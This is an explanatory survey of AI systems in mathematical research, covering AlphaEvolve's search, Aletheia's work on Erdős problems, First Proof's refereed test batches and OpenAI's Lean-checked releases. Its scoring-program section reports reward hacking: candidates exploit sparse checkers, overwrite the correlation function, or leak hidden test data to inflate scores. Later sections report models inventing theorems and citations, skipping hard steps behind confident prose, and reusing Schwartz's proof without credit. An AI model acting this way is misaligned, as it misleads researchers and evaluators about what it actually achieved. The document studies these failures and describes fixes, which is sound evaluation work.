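Only part of this worked in four dimensions. AlphaEvolve found sets of size ⅛p⁴ + (19/32)p³ + (11/16)p², with an error of order p^(3/2). Deep Think's proof showed that the error came from elliptic curves, a more advanced subject, and AlphaProof could not handle the argument. There was also no exact formula to compare with the recorded sizes, so Georgiev and colleagues had to check the proof themselves, as they did in five dimensions. Both automatic checks failed because of the elliptic curves, so using several checks gave less protection than their number suggested.

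The four-dimensional set is close to one already in the literature. After a simple change of variables, the two differ only within a three-dimensional slice. Nobody had given AlphaEvolve the paper describing the earlier set. Georgiev and colleagues think a person could have found the new version by trial and error, but only after a long time.

### Cheap models and expert hints

Georgiev and colleagues also tested how much the choice of language model matters. On the first autocorrelation inequality, they ran 50 experiments with a cheap model and 20 with one that cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls to beat the published record, but still cost much less, at a few dollars in total. Runs that used only the expensive model sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in a cheaper one, perhaps because the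 weaker model's suggestions were more varied.

This did not carry over to the harder problem of Nikodym sets, where the cheap model never produced the most elaborate constructions. A Nikodym set is related to the Kakeya set and is defined so that every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set.

Nikodym sets also gave the clearest example of how a hint can help. In two dimensions, with a number system of size q where q is the square of a prime, the space has q² points, and mathematicians already knew how to build sets that leave out about q^(3/2) of them. Without hints, AlphaEvolve's sets left out only on the order of q log q. For q = 101², ignoring constant factors, that is about 94,000 points instead of about a million. The team then reran the experiment, telling the system that the better size was possible but not how to achieve it. AlphaEvolve immediately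 found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^(3/2) points, and eventually several that matched the known result.

This is good evidence that prompts matter, but such a hint is only available when somebody already knows the answer. With an open problem, the user has to guess what is achievable.

AlphaEvolve also generally did much better when its user was a specialist in the problem. For example, it could not beat the record for difference bases until the team showed it code for a classical construction. Part of the specialist's job is to design the score. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that every pair touches, the team could have counted the touching cylinders, but a small improvement in position would usually have left that count unchanged. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster because it rewarded each small improvement.

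In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve proposed a Nikodym set built from complicated surfaces that were difficult for Deep Think to analyse. The mathematicians then replaced these with simpler surfaces, added some ideas from probability, and obtained a better construction than both AlphaEvolve's and the previous record.

### When the scoring program is wrong

On the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried, AlphaEvolve exploited the checker. They asked for a function that made a certain ratio of integrals large, and the scoring program estimated the integrals from a limited number of sample values. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function whose score was far too high. The team could tell at once because mathematicians had proved that the ratio cannot exceed 0.411. On a problem without a known limit, a false record that narrowly beat the old one would be harder to spot.

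They call this the "cheating phenomenon", though it requires no intent to deceive. Another common problem was that the scoring program tested a condition only at selected points when it should hold everywhere.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose the task is to find the smallest c for which

f(x) = x² − x + c

is never negative between 0 and 1. Since x² − x + ¼ = (x − ½)², the answer is c = ¼. Now suppose the scoring program tests only x = 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. It will accept c = 2/9, or about 0.222, because f is then zero at ⅓ and ⅔ and positive at the two ends. But f(½) = −1/36. The search has "improved" on an answer that nobody can improve.

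A finer grid reduces the error in this case. With 999 equal intervals, the smallest accepted c is too low by about 0.00000025. But no grid is fine enough if candidates may be any function. On a grid with spacing 1/n, the function 1 − 5 sin²(πnx) equals 1 at every grid point and −4 halfway between neighboring points.

One repair is to bound how far the function can fall between grid points. If its slope is never steeper than M and the spacing is h, then every x is within h/2 of a grid point, so f(x) is at most Mh/2 below the value there. The scoring program should therefore require f ≥ Mh/2 at every grid point, instead of f ≥ 0. For the quadratic, M is 1, and with 1,000 intervals the new rule accepts nothing below c = 0.2505. This is slightly worse than the true optimum, but every accepted function is non-negative. For the wavy function, M is 5πn, so the rule requires a value of at least 7.85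 at the grid points and rejects the function, which only reaches 1. The user has to derive M from the formula rather than measure the slope at the grid points, because the wavy function is level at each of them.

Another fix is to restrict the candidates. Georgiev and colleagues say that if they returned to their first problem, they would allow only functions made of flat pieces of fixed width, so that a finite number of values would describe each function completely. For the uncertainty principle, they also wrote a slower but more reliable scoring program that used exact fractions instead of rounded decimals.

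Benchmarks in this field have had cruder faults. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found several while adapting scoring programs from earlier work:

- A task on cleaning up a noisy signal did not check the length of the output. A candidate that returned just two numbers scored 0.926, and the best legitimate score was 0.795.
- On the same task, candidates ran in the same process as the scoring code. One could replace the function that measured correlation with a function that returned a billion, for a score of 200 million.
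- A task on reordering the rows of a table did not check that the output contained the original rows. A candidate that repeated one made-up row scored 0.994. The best honest reordering scored 0.737.
- A task on sharing out computing work was supposed to keep the next workload hidden. Some candidates printed the data they received, and later candidates contained the answers. This raised the best score from 0.153 to 0.201.

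They corrected these by checking outputs against the original data, running candidates separately from the scoring code, and hiding whatever the candidates printed.

The signal task still has a problem that no such correction can fix. Its score rewards smoothness, and the true signal is not perfectly smooth, so it scores only 0.727. All five systems that Farahbakhsh and colleagues compared scored higher. Above 0.727, a higher score can't mean a closer match to the signal, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

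### How much the evolutionary search contributes

AlphaEvolve's results depend on the language model, the scoring program, how the problem is posed, advice from experts, and the evolutionary algorithm that chooses which programs to revise. Georgiev and colleagues varied the number of parallel threads and the model to see what affects performance. Several later papers have used the open systems to compare the evolutionary algorithm with simpler methods.

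*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison. It tested 30 search strategies against a baseline that always revised the best program so far, with no islands or archive. The tests used four open models on three mathematical problems, with more than 3.1 million model calls in total. For each combination of model and problem, every strategy had the same number of calls.

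No strategy was reliably better than the baseline. The most successful one revised the best program, as the baseline did, except that 20% of the time it picked any earlier program at random. In simulated comparisons, it beat the baseline on at least seven of the twelve combinations 91% of the time. A strategy with no real advantage would do that well only about 2% of the time (p = 0.023), but with 30 strategies tested, one such result could easily be luck. A standard correction for this raised the p-value to 0.68. The full OpenEvolve recipe came last, winning most of the combinations in 3% of the simulated comparisons.

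The models were fairly small, and each strategy had only five runs per combination, so the study could have missed a modest advantage. Because the baseline also keeps the basic loop of scoring, storing and revising, the study casts doubt on the value of the more elaborate components but not of the loop itself.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, went further and removed the loop. They took nine of AlphaEvolve's problems and gave each method $20 per problem. Independent samples from Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no feedback, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine. A second baseline generated programs in batches and showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so these counts are rough. On the kissing number, both baselines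 reached 438, ahead of ShinkaEvolve's 402. AlphaEvolve reached 593, but it probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice.

How the problem was posed made more difference. With AlphaEvolve's original version of the uncertainty problem, all the methods reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem themselves to allow a larger class of functions, and the baselines and ShinkaEvolve reached 0.3482. Georgiev and colleagues also changed the formulation themselves, going from 0.3521 to 0.3216 by switching to a different family of polynomials.

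Smith's experiment in biology suggests the same. He built an agent that had to state a hypothesis, predict the result, write code, test it and explain any discrepancy. It produced a program for finding recurring patterns in DNA that outperformed a standard tool. He then removed parts of the procedure, following a preregistered plan. Seven of ten versions failed to beat independent samples from the same model. The full procedure did worse than independent sampling and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version gave the model only the problem, the interface and its last attempt.

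The language model can also contribute little to a record-breaking result. In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026), a 400-line script used Claude Fable 5.1 to improve a circle-packing program over one night on a home computer, for $27.72. The resulting packings beat ten records on Packomania, a website that has collected the best known packings since 1998. A separate program that shared no code with the solver checked every circle with zero tolerance, and Packomania accepted the results.

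But Sander's table shows that the starting program had already beaten all ten records before the model changed anything. Its total score over twelve targets was 59.39, and fourteen rounds of changes raised this to 59.98. Based on the totals in the paper, about three-quarters of the gain over the old records came from the starting program. Nearly all of the later gain came in the first five rounds, which cost $4.96. The remaining rounds cost $22.76 and raised the score by only 0.02. All ten records were for between 101 and 114 circles. The script failed to beat the records for 26 and 32 circles, which suggests that the larger cases had received less attention.

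*Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on the other side. A language model labelled each program with the ideas it used, and the harness favoured programs whose ideas were more common among high scorers than among low scorers. On a set of combinatorial problems, this beat choosing the best program, choosing among the top five, and choosing at random. Most of the benefit came from learning which ideas to avoid. The result is compatible with that of Gupta and colleagues, who found strategies that helped with particular models and problems but found none that helped everywhere. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) adds that the leading strategy on a single problem can change with the budget.

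Faced with the same uncertainty, Farahbakhsh and colleagues instead conclude that the model should run the search. In AgentDiscover, a coding agent looks up earlier attempts in a database, runs its own experiments, and decides what to submit and when to change direction. When every system used Claude Opus 4.6, AgentDiscover had the best score on seven of eleven tasks and tied for the best on the other four. On a task of speeding up a program for a simulated processor, it got the program down to 1,016 cycles after spending $25, while the best of four rival systems had reached only 1,098 after spending $118. Each result is from a single run, so the small differences may be noise, but the gap on the processor task is large. Gupta and colleagues did not test a system like this, and their models would probably have been too weak for it.

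Gupta and colleagues offer a way to use fixed strategies without choosing one in advance. Halfway through a run, the ranking of scores predicted the final ranking fairly well, with a correlation above 0.7 in eleven of the twelve combinations. They therefore started twelve runs with various strategies and cut them to five, then two, then one. This used no more computing than five full runs of the baseline and raised the average score from 84.35% to 85.75%.

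## Erdős problems and First Proof: proofs read by mathematicians

AlphaEvolve works on problems where a program can score the answer, but most mathematical proofs cannot be scored this way. When the Kakeya work led to proofs that AlphaProof could not translate into Lean, Georgiev and colleagues had to check them by hand.

Someone who checks a proof by reading it looks first for errors, but also has to ask whether the argument proves the statement its author had in mind and whether somebody has proved that statement before. The last two questions mattered a great deal when Google DeepMind tried an AI agent on hundreds of old problems.

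### Aletheia and 700 open problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed a huge number of problems, scattered across many sources. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects them and labels each one open or solved. At the end of October 2025 it listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them labelled open, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of case studies.

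In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe running Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on 700 problems labeled "open". Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and a language model inside the agent checks them and discards those it finds faulty.

| Stage | Number left | What removed the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Problems labelled open | 700 | |
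| Candidate solutions | 212 | Aletheia's own checker |
| Solutions with a clear grade | 200 | Mathematicians found 12 too ambiguous to grade |
| Technically correct under some reading of the problem | 63 | Mathematicians found 137 wrong |
| Correct under the intended reading | 13 | Mathematicians found that 50 answered a different question |
| Apparently new | 5 | Eight problems already had solutions in the literature |

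Mathematicians on the project read the proofs first. Most were not specialists in the problems they received, and they concentrated on ruling out bad proofs quickly, which left 27. Specialists on the team then checked those 27 in detail, and the team consulted outside experts about proofs that seemed correct but might not be new. Since only 27 proofs passed the first round, at least 36 of the 63 technically correct ones must have been rejected there, presumably because they answered a question other than the intended one.

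Aletheia's checker therefore had a precision of 31.5% if any valid argument counts, 6.5% if the argument must address the intended problem, and 2.5% if it must also be new.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Looking for mistakes in the reasoning would not have caught the 50 proofs that answered a different question.

Suppose a list of problems includes "Prove that every infinite set of positive whole numbers contains numbers a, b and c with a + c = 2b." Taken literally, the statement can be proved in one line by choosing the same number for all three. The person who posed it surely meant three different numbers, evenly spaced. That version is false, because the powers of 2 (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) contain no such triple.

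A proof assistant would not help here. If the formal statement allowed a, b and c to be equal, Lean would correctly accept the one-line proof. More samples would not help either, since a generator that has found an easy interpretation of the problem will probably find it again.

Knowing the subject does help. A mathematician who sees a three-line solution to an Erdős problem will first suspect that the problem was misstated, and may go back to the paper where Erdős posed it to see what he intended. That takes time, and the mathematician can't ask Erdős, who died in 1996.

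### Novelty needs its own check

The 13 problems that Feng and colleagues call "addressed" are those with a proof that was correct under the intended reading. Five had solutions that seemed to be new, and eight already had solutions in the literature. Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems were still labelled "open" because they were obscure rather than difficult.

They also revised their own count within a week of first posting the paper. An earlier version had treated the solution to problem 935 as new, but they reclassified it as an "independent rediscovery", which left five new solutions.

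In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, but the model had found those solutions in published papers. Bloom objected that "open" on his website means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and Weil deleted the post. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, a set of case studies that OpenAI released the following month, describes the same work accurately. It lists ten problems for which the model located published solutions and ten more for which it located partial progress.

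Those finds were useful because mathematicians had wasted effort on Erdős problems that somebody had already solved, and a search that recognises an old theorem under different terminology can prevent that. But the announcement described search results as discoveries, which was wrong even if every proof was correct.

A formal proof does not show that a result is new. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and Harmonic's system Aristotle translated them into Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that one of these problems, number 397, had appeared in the 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Others, such as number 728, were open but were solved with known methods.

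Feng and colleagues write "seemingly novel" because even many failed searches can't prove that a result is new, though a single reference can prove that it is old. They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training text without any sign of where it came from. A person who had read the argument might remember it and cite it. With a model, the reader has to find the source unaided, and the source may state the result in quite different terms.

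### Why 13 out of 700 is not a success rate

These figures don't give Aletheia's success rate on open Erdős problems. Eight of the 13 problems were not open, so 13 out of 700, or about 2%, is not that rate. Neither is the 0.7% from counting only the five apparently new solutions, because the 700 were not all open either. Nobody knows how many of the others have solutions in forgotten papers, or wording that doesn't match what Erdős meant.

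The agent's checker also discarded its attempts at 488 problems, and the counts at each stage don't show how many of those attempts were correct. The problems vary in difficulty, too. Specialists have failed for decades to solve some of them, while others may never have had a serious attempt, so a percentage from this list would not apply to a different one.

Public records of AI successes are even less suitable for working out a success rate, because people have little reason to report every failed attempt. Terence Tao maintains a wiki that tracks AI contributions to Erdős problems, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it as an observational register of varied activity.

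A meaningful success rate requires a list of problems fixed beforehand, a set budget and a uniform check. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) met these conditions by giving each model $300 per problem on 68 open problems chosen in advance and accepting only formally verified solutions. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, solved two, or about 3%, and the other models solved none. These results apply only to those 68 problems at that budget.

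### First Proof: an informal first batch

First Proof, a project that 11 mathematicians started in February 2026, avoids some of the difficulties with Erdős problems. Its test problems come from the contributors' own research. Each contributor has already proved the result but not published it, so each problem's intended meaning is clear and the answer should not be in any model's training text.

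On 5 February, the organisers released the first batch of ten lemmas, which are minor theorems on the way to a larger result, and gave everybody about a week. Howlett (2026, *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*) reported in Scientific American that language models had produced confident proofs of all ten lemmas in the organisers' own trials, but only two were correct. The precautions about novelty had also partly failed, since a nearly identical proof of the ninth lemma already existed and an archived copy of one organiser's website contained a sketch of a proof of the first. The models still failed to fill in that sketch.

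OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems on 14 February, using an unreleased model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six had a high chance of being correct, but six days later the company lowered the number to five. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that the company had at first thought its proof of problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. OpenAI had posted the incorrect proof even though it employs strong mathematicians, had obtained feedback from experts, and knew that many people would examine whatever it posted.

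It is also unclear how much of the work the model did. OpenAI says its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful, asked for clearer versions of some passages after experts commented, and passed proofs back and forth between the model and ChatGPT. For some problems, the staff used their judgement to choose the best of a few attempts. The company called the process a "fast sprint" and acknowledged it was less clean than a controlled evaluation.

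Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, which seemed to solve six of the ten, though experts disagreed about one of the proofs. A later article, *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026), reported that AI systems had together solved as many as eight problems, at least partially. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Howlett that they had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Some proofs overstated a real theorem they cited, and others had a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation.

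Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said the first round showed them how difficult checking can be. Readers judge a human proof partly by its fluency, because a person who uses the technical vocabulary correctly rarely makes elementary errors, but this doesn't work for a language model's proof. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet. The first round had no funding or formal grading, only an online message board.

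### The second batch

The organisers then set up a foundation and designed a stricter test, with results in June 2026. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

Contributors supplied problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages, and stated in advance what was new in their argument and how long it had taken them. An expert refereed each human proof. The contributors then tried the problems on several leading models, through a service that kept no data, with a limit of 30 minutes. These tests helped check the problems' novelty, and the organisers dropped two because a model's answer or search showed that they followed quickly from published work.

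None of the models in these trials solved any of the ten remaining problems. This selection makes the test harder than a random sample of research lemmas, so its scores probably understate how often such systems can prove the small results that come up in everyday research.

The organisers ran every system themselves. Each had 24 hours and one attempt, with no human help. Four systems took part:

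- ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt for each problem.
- ProofCouncil, a harness by a team mainly from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University. It relied mostly on GPT-5.5 Pro and called three other models as well.
- The Moonshot harness from the University of California, Los Angeles, also based on GPT-5.5 Pro.
- Momus, a Princeton harness based on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The four systems returned 39 solutions. ProofCouncil had none for problem 6 because of repeated errors in OpenAI's service.

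Thirty specialists, three for each problem, refereed the solutions, mostly at a two-day meeting at Harvard. Each solution had a random animal name, so the referees did not know which system had written it. Two or three referees read each solution and chose one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. An editorial board combined the reports on each solution into one verdict.

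A solution passed if it needed no more than minor revisions. The organisers told referees to choose "minor" for a proof with a mathematical gap only if they were confident enough in a specialist's ability to repair it that they would not need to see the repair. A correct and comprehensible proof had to be rated at least "minor", however bad its writing or citations. A pass therefore means that the mathematics is correct, or very nearly so.

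Nature described the test as the first to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians.

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | about $1,014 |

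Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* credits the best system with "six or seven" correct answers. The uncertainty is over problem 6, which ProofCouncil would plausibly have passed if the service had worked, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro got a flawless grade on it on its own. The Princeton team also reported that technical faults corrupted its run, so Momus may have been better than its score.

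The UCLA harness passed the same five problems as a single prompt to its base model, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil, by contrast, solved problems 3 and 5, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone did not. But with ten problems and one run each, the difference between five passes and six is too small to rank the systems.

These costs cover only the generators. The checking took at least 78 expert reports, and the first batch had shown why they were needed. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost about $12 per problem, so the referees' time was almost certainly the scarcer resource.

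### What the systems could and could not prove

The most impressive success was on Problem 5. It concerns an equation for a quantity that spreads like heat while random noise disturbs it at every point, with an extra push whenever it crosses zero. The question was whether the system can have more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. The push is concentrated so sharply at zero that classical methods do not apply. The human authors needed four to five weeks and both kinds of specialist, some with an idea for the overall proof and others who could supply the estimates.

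ProofCouncil proved that there is at most one equilibrium. Its proof used a different approach from the authors' and included a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless. The run cost $313.

All four systems solved problem 7, which asked whether a newly defined geometric object can always be shrunk to a point. It can't, and one counterexample is enough to prove it. The human authors had spent two or three hours trying to extend a partial proof, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. The contributor had said in advance that the challenge was understanding the definition.

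Nobody solved problem 4, on maps between four-dimensional boxes, though its author estimated that solving it took him about two weeks at a third of his working time. ProofCouncil spent $951 on it, more than on any other problem. Its solution made some progress and stated clearly that it did not prove the result. Other unsuccessful solutions were also presented as partial, so not all 22 that failed were false claims of a proof.

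Problem 3 shows that a pass can depend on what people count as an answer. The task is to find the probabilities *p* for which a certain inequality about weighted coin tosses always holds. Nobody has a complete answer. The authors suspected that the inequality holds for every *p* up to 1/3, but their proof covers only *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for *p* = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, as well as for an apparently new family of fractions. It also gave counterexamples for almost all larger values. It missed the authors' main idea, a link to an old conjecture about sums, but the referees still recommended minor revisions because what it had proved was correct and new.

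### Recurring faults

The referees repeatedly found proofs that worked out routine steps in great detail but skipped difficult ones. On problem 8, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro explained the easy parts clearly and at length, then covered the crucial step with one vague paragraph, an appeal to standard arguments and citations to important but irrelevant works. Someone reading quickly might well take the care in the easy parts as a sign that the whole proof was sound.

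False citations were most damaging when they replaced the hard step of a proof. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer from a theorem it claimed to quote from an earlier paper by the problem's author. The paper contains no such theorem, and the one the model invented was essentially equivalent to the statement it had to prove. On problem 3, the model attributed two key lemmas to sources that don't contain them, and one was so strong that a slightly weaker version is an open conjecture.

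In a subtler case, on Problem 5, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a real result but claimed that it held for every starting state. The original result holds for almost every starting state, which allows exceptions of probability zero, and ruling out those exceptions was the main difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error.

Looking up the citation would catch the invented theorem, just as it would the invented court cases in *Mata v. Avianca*. To catch the problem with the result about almost every state, a checker has to open the source, find the theorem, compare its conditions with those in the proof and understand why they matter. The academic harnesses included attempts to check citations, but many errors still got through.

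Even an entirely correct proof can have another fault, uncredited borrowing. Problem 2 is a variant of a question about how short a strip of paper can be, relative to its width, and still form a Möbius band. Richard Schwartz, who contributed the problem, had settled the original question, which had been open for almost 50 years, in a paper published in 2025. He predicted that a good graduate student who knew his proof could do the variant fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years.

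Three systems solved it, all by adapting his proof. ProofCouncil followed parts of the paper line by line, including the labels B, T, D and H, but never cited it. The UCLA harness used the same labels and cited two older papers on the subject but not his. One referee, apparently the paper's author, found it "pretty shocking that mine is not" among the references. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited the paper, but only as background to another part of the argument.

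All three received "minor revisions". Abouzaid and colleagues say that a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's version immediately if a person had submitted it. The missing citation is unfair to Schwartz and misleads anyone trying to judge the system. A reader who didn't know his paper would credit the system with an idea that took him about four years, when the system had done something closer to the graduate student's exercise.

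### Where the referees disagreed

Most disagreements between referees were about how serious a fault was. For example, one referee rated ProofCouncil's solution to problem 1 essentially flawless and the other asked for minor revisions to the wording, but both ratings counted as a pass.

Problem 8 was harder to settle. ProofCouncil's proof relied on a "fact" for which it cited two sources, but one covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof, without finding a complete one. They debated between "major revisions" and "reject", a choice that depended partly on guessing how hard the unproved fact would be to prove. The editors chose to reject.

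On problem 10, one referee placed ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution between the same two grades. Another referee expected that an expert would need two days to a week to repair ProofCouncil's solution, even though its approach was right. By comparison, the contributor thought a strong graduate student would need two or three weeks for the whole proof.

The published verdicts don't show how often the referees pass a wrong proof, since nobody has a better check to compare them with. Using several referees helps, but those who share a speciality may miss the same errors, and the referees here could also ask one another mathematical questions for clarification. For problem 6, one referee called the UCLA proof essentially flawless on a technical level but warned that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

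### The third batch

First Proof published a third batch on 14 October 2026, with ten new problems whose known proofs ran to at most 12 pages. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), about 30 referees again worked blind but now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a correct proof with plagiarized ideas no longer had to get the same grade as one that needed a small repair.

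Scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), whose system later attempted the same problems. Leaving a problem blank scored zero, so a wrong proof could score lower than no proof. Kalai and colleagues found that most benchmarks lack this incentive.

| System | Main models | Correct out of 10 |
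|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege, a set of instructions and code from Anthropic, declined to answer five of the ten problems. This left the referees with five fewer proofs to read, but the answers it submitted were no more reliable than GPT-6 Astra's. Three of Siege's five solutions were correct, compared with seven of Astra's ten.

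Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. First Proof (2026) gives the cost as $36 for GPT-6 Astra and $1,888 for ProofCouncil, so the two extra problems ProofCouncil solved cost more than $900 each. The organisers worry that spending on this scale could become a barrier to basic research. They also say that both systems solved two more problems than in June. ProofCouncil's graded passes rose from six to nine, so this is true of it only if it gets credit for problem 6 in June, for which it submitted nothing. The two batches had different problems, so they don't measure progress exactly, but a rise in correct solutions alongside a fall in cost is hard to explain by the choice of problems alone.

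Humanize was the first entrant built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its submissions cost about $2,000 in total, and all of them contained major errors. Referees found Humanize generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

According to First Proof, the leading models cited earlier work much better than before, but referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. ProofCouncil was the best system, but a third of its solutions had negative average scores for exposition, so referees often had to work hard to confirm even its correct solutions.

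## OpenAI's 2026 mathematics releases: proofs checked in Lean

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts. Reviewing them as First Proof did, with at least two expert reports on each, would require more than 1,400 reports. OpenAI instead relied for much of the checking on Lean, the proof assistant that had verified AlphaProof's proof about Kakeya sets. This was the fourth of five releases between May and October, and the checking differed between releases.

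### What Lean certifies

A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs in a programming language. Here is a very short one:

```
theorem square_nonneg (x : ℝ) : 0 ≤ x ^ 2 := by positivity
```

The part before `:=` is the statement that the square of any real number x is at least zero. The part after it is the proof, here an instruction to run a routine that builds one. A small program at the centre of Lean then checks every step of the proof against fixed rules of logic, whether a person or a model wrote it.

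A Lean file can compile even if its proof has a gap. An author can write the keyword `sorry` in place of a proof, which Lean accepts with a warning even if the statement is 1 = 2, or declare an extra axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. A reviewer therefore has to confirm that the proof contains no `sorry` and uses only the standard axioms, which can be done by having Lean list the axioms the proof depends on. If it passes, the formal statement follows from the standard axioms, and nobody has to read the proof to confirm that.

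Even when Lean has checked a proof, a person still has to read the formal statement. Lean's mathematical library, for example, defines division by zero as zero to keep many formulas simple. Lean therefore accepts 1/0 = 0 as a theorem, and a reader who doesn't know the convention will misunderstand it. Epoch AI, which ran the FrontierMath Erdős test, had AI write the formal statements for 18 of the test's 68 problems and warned that errors may remain because its staff are not Lean experts.

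Most results also come with a proof in ordinary prose, which is the version mathematicians read. If the Lean proof uses a different argument, Lean has verified the theorem but not the paper's proof. Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't establish whether the result is new, as some of the Erdős proofs showed, or whether anyone needs it.

### From nine readers to a Lean file

The May release had the most traditional check. It concerned how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. Since Erdős first studied this problem, most mathematicians had believed that a square grid gave essentially the largest possible count. OpenAI announced that an internal model had found an infinite family of arrangements that exceed the grid's count by a factor that grows as a power of n.

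Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper that restated the model's argument in a form people could follow and compared it with earlier work in number theory. The nine included the Fields medallist Tim Gowers and Thomas Bloom, who had objected to OpenAI's claims about Erdős problems the previous October.

In August OpenAI released ten results at once, including new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and a disproof of a well-known conjecture about infinite groups. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of Astra generated the arguments. People used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. The announcement names no outside referees, and OpenAI itself takes responsibility for the correctness of the proofs.

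Finding the solutions to the ten problems cost about $2,000 in total, or about $200 each, at the public prices of another model. Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* gives this total. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI had spent less than $2,000 on each problem, but OpenAI's figure is for the total number of tokens needed for "these problems". It doesn't include writing up or formalising the solutions. As Willison points out, OpenAI also didn't report how much it had spent on problems that the model failed to solve.

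### Navier–Stokes

The September result was far more expensive. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, claims that it can.

About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. Willison quotes OpenAI's figures of 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion tokens of output. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

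The official description of the Navier-Stokes problem lists four statements, A to D, and proving any one of them would settle it. OpenAI says it has proved both C and D, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. Statement C is that, in unbounded space, some smooth starting flow with a smooth outside force acting on it cannot stay smooth forever. Statement D is the same claim for a flow that is periodic in space.

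Lean was well suited to this problem because mathematicians had long agreed on the wording of the statements, so a reader could compare the formal version with that wording. Quanta describes this comparison as the crucial part that people still have to do. Once they have done it, they have strong reason to believe the result without following an argument of more than a hundred pages.

The Lean proof did not settle who deserved credit. The model relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been using AI models on closely related problems, alleged that OpenAI had drawn on their unpublished work. OpenAI denies this. More than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement saying that OpenAI had rushed the announcement, leaving no time for a proper write-up or citations, according to Infobae's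 *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

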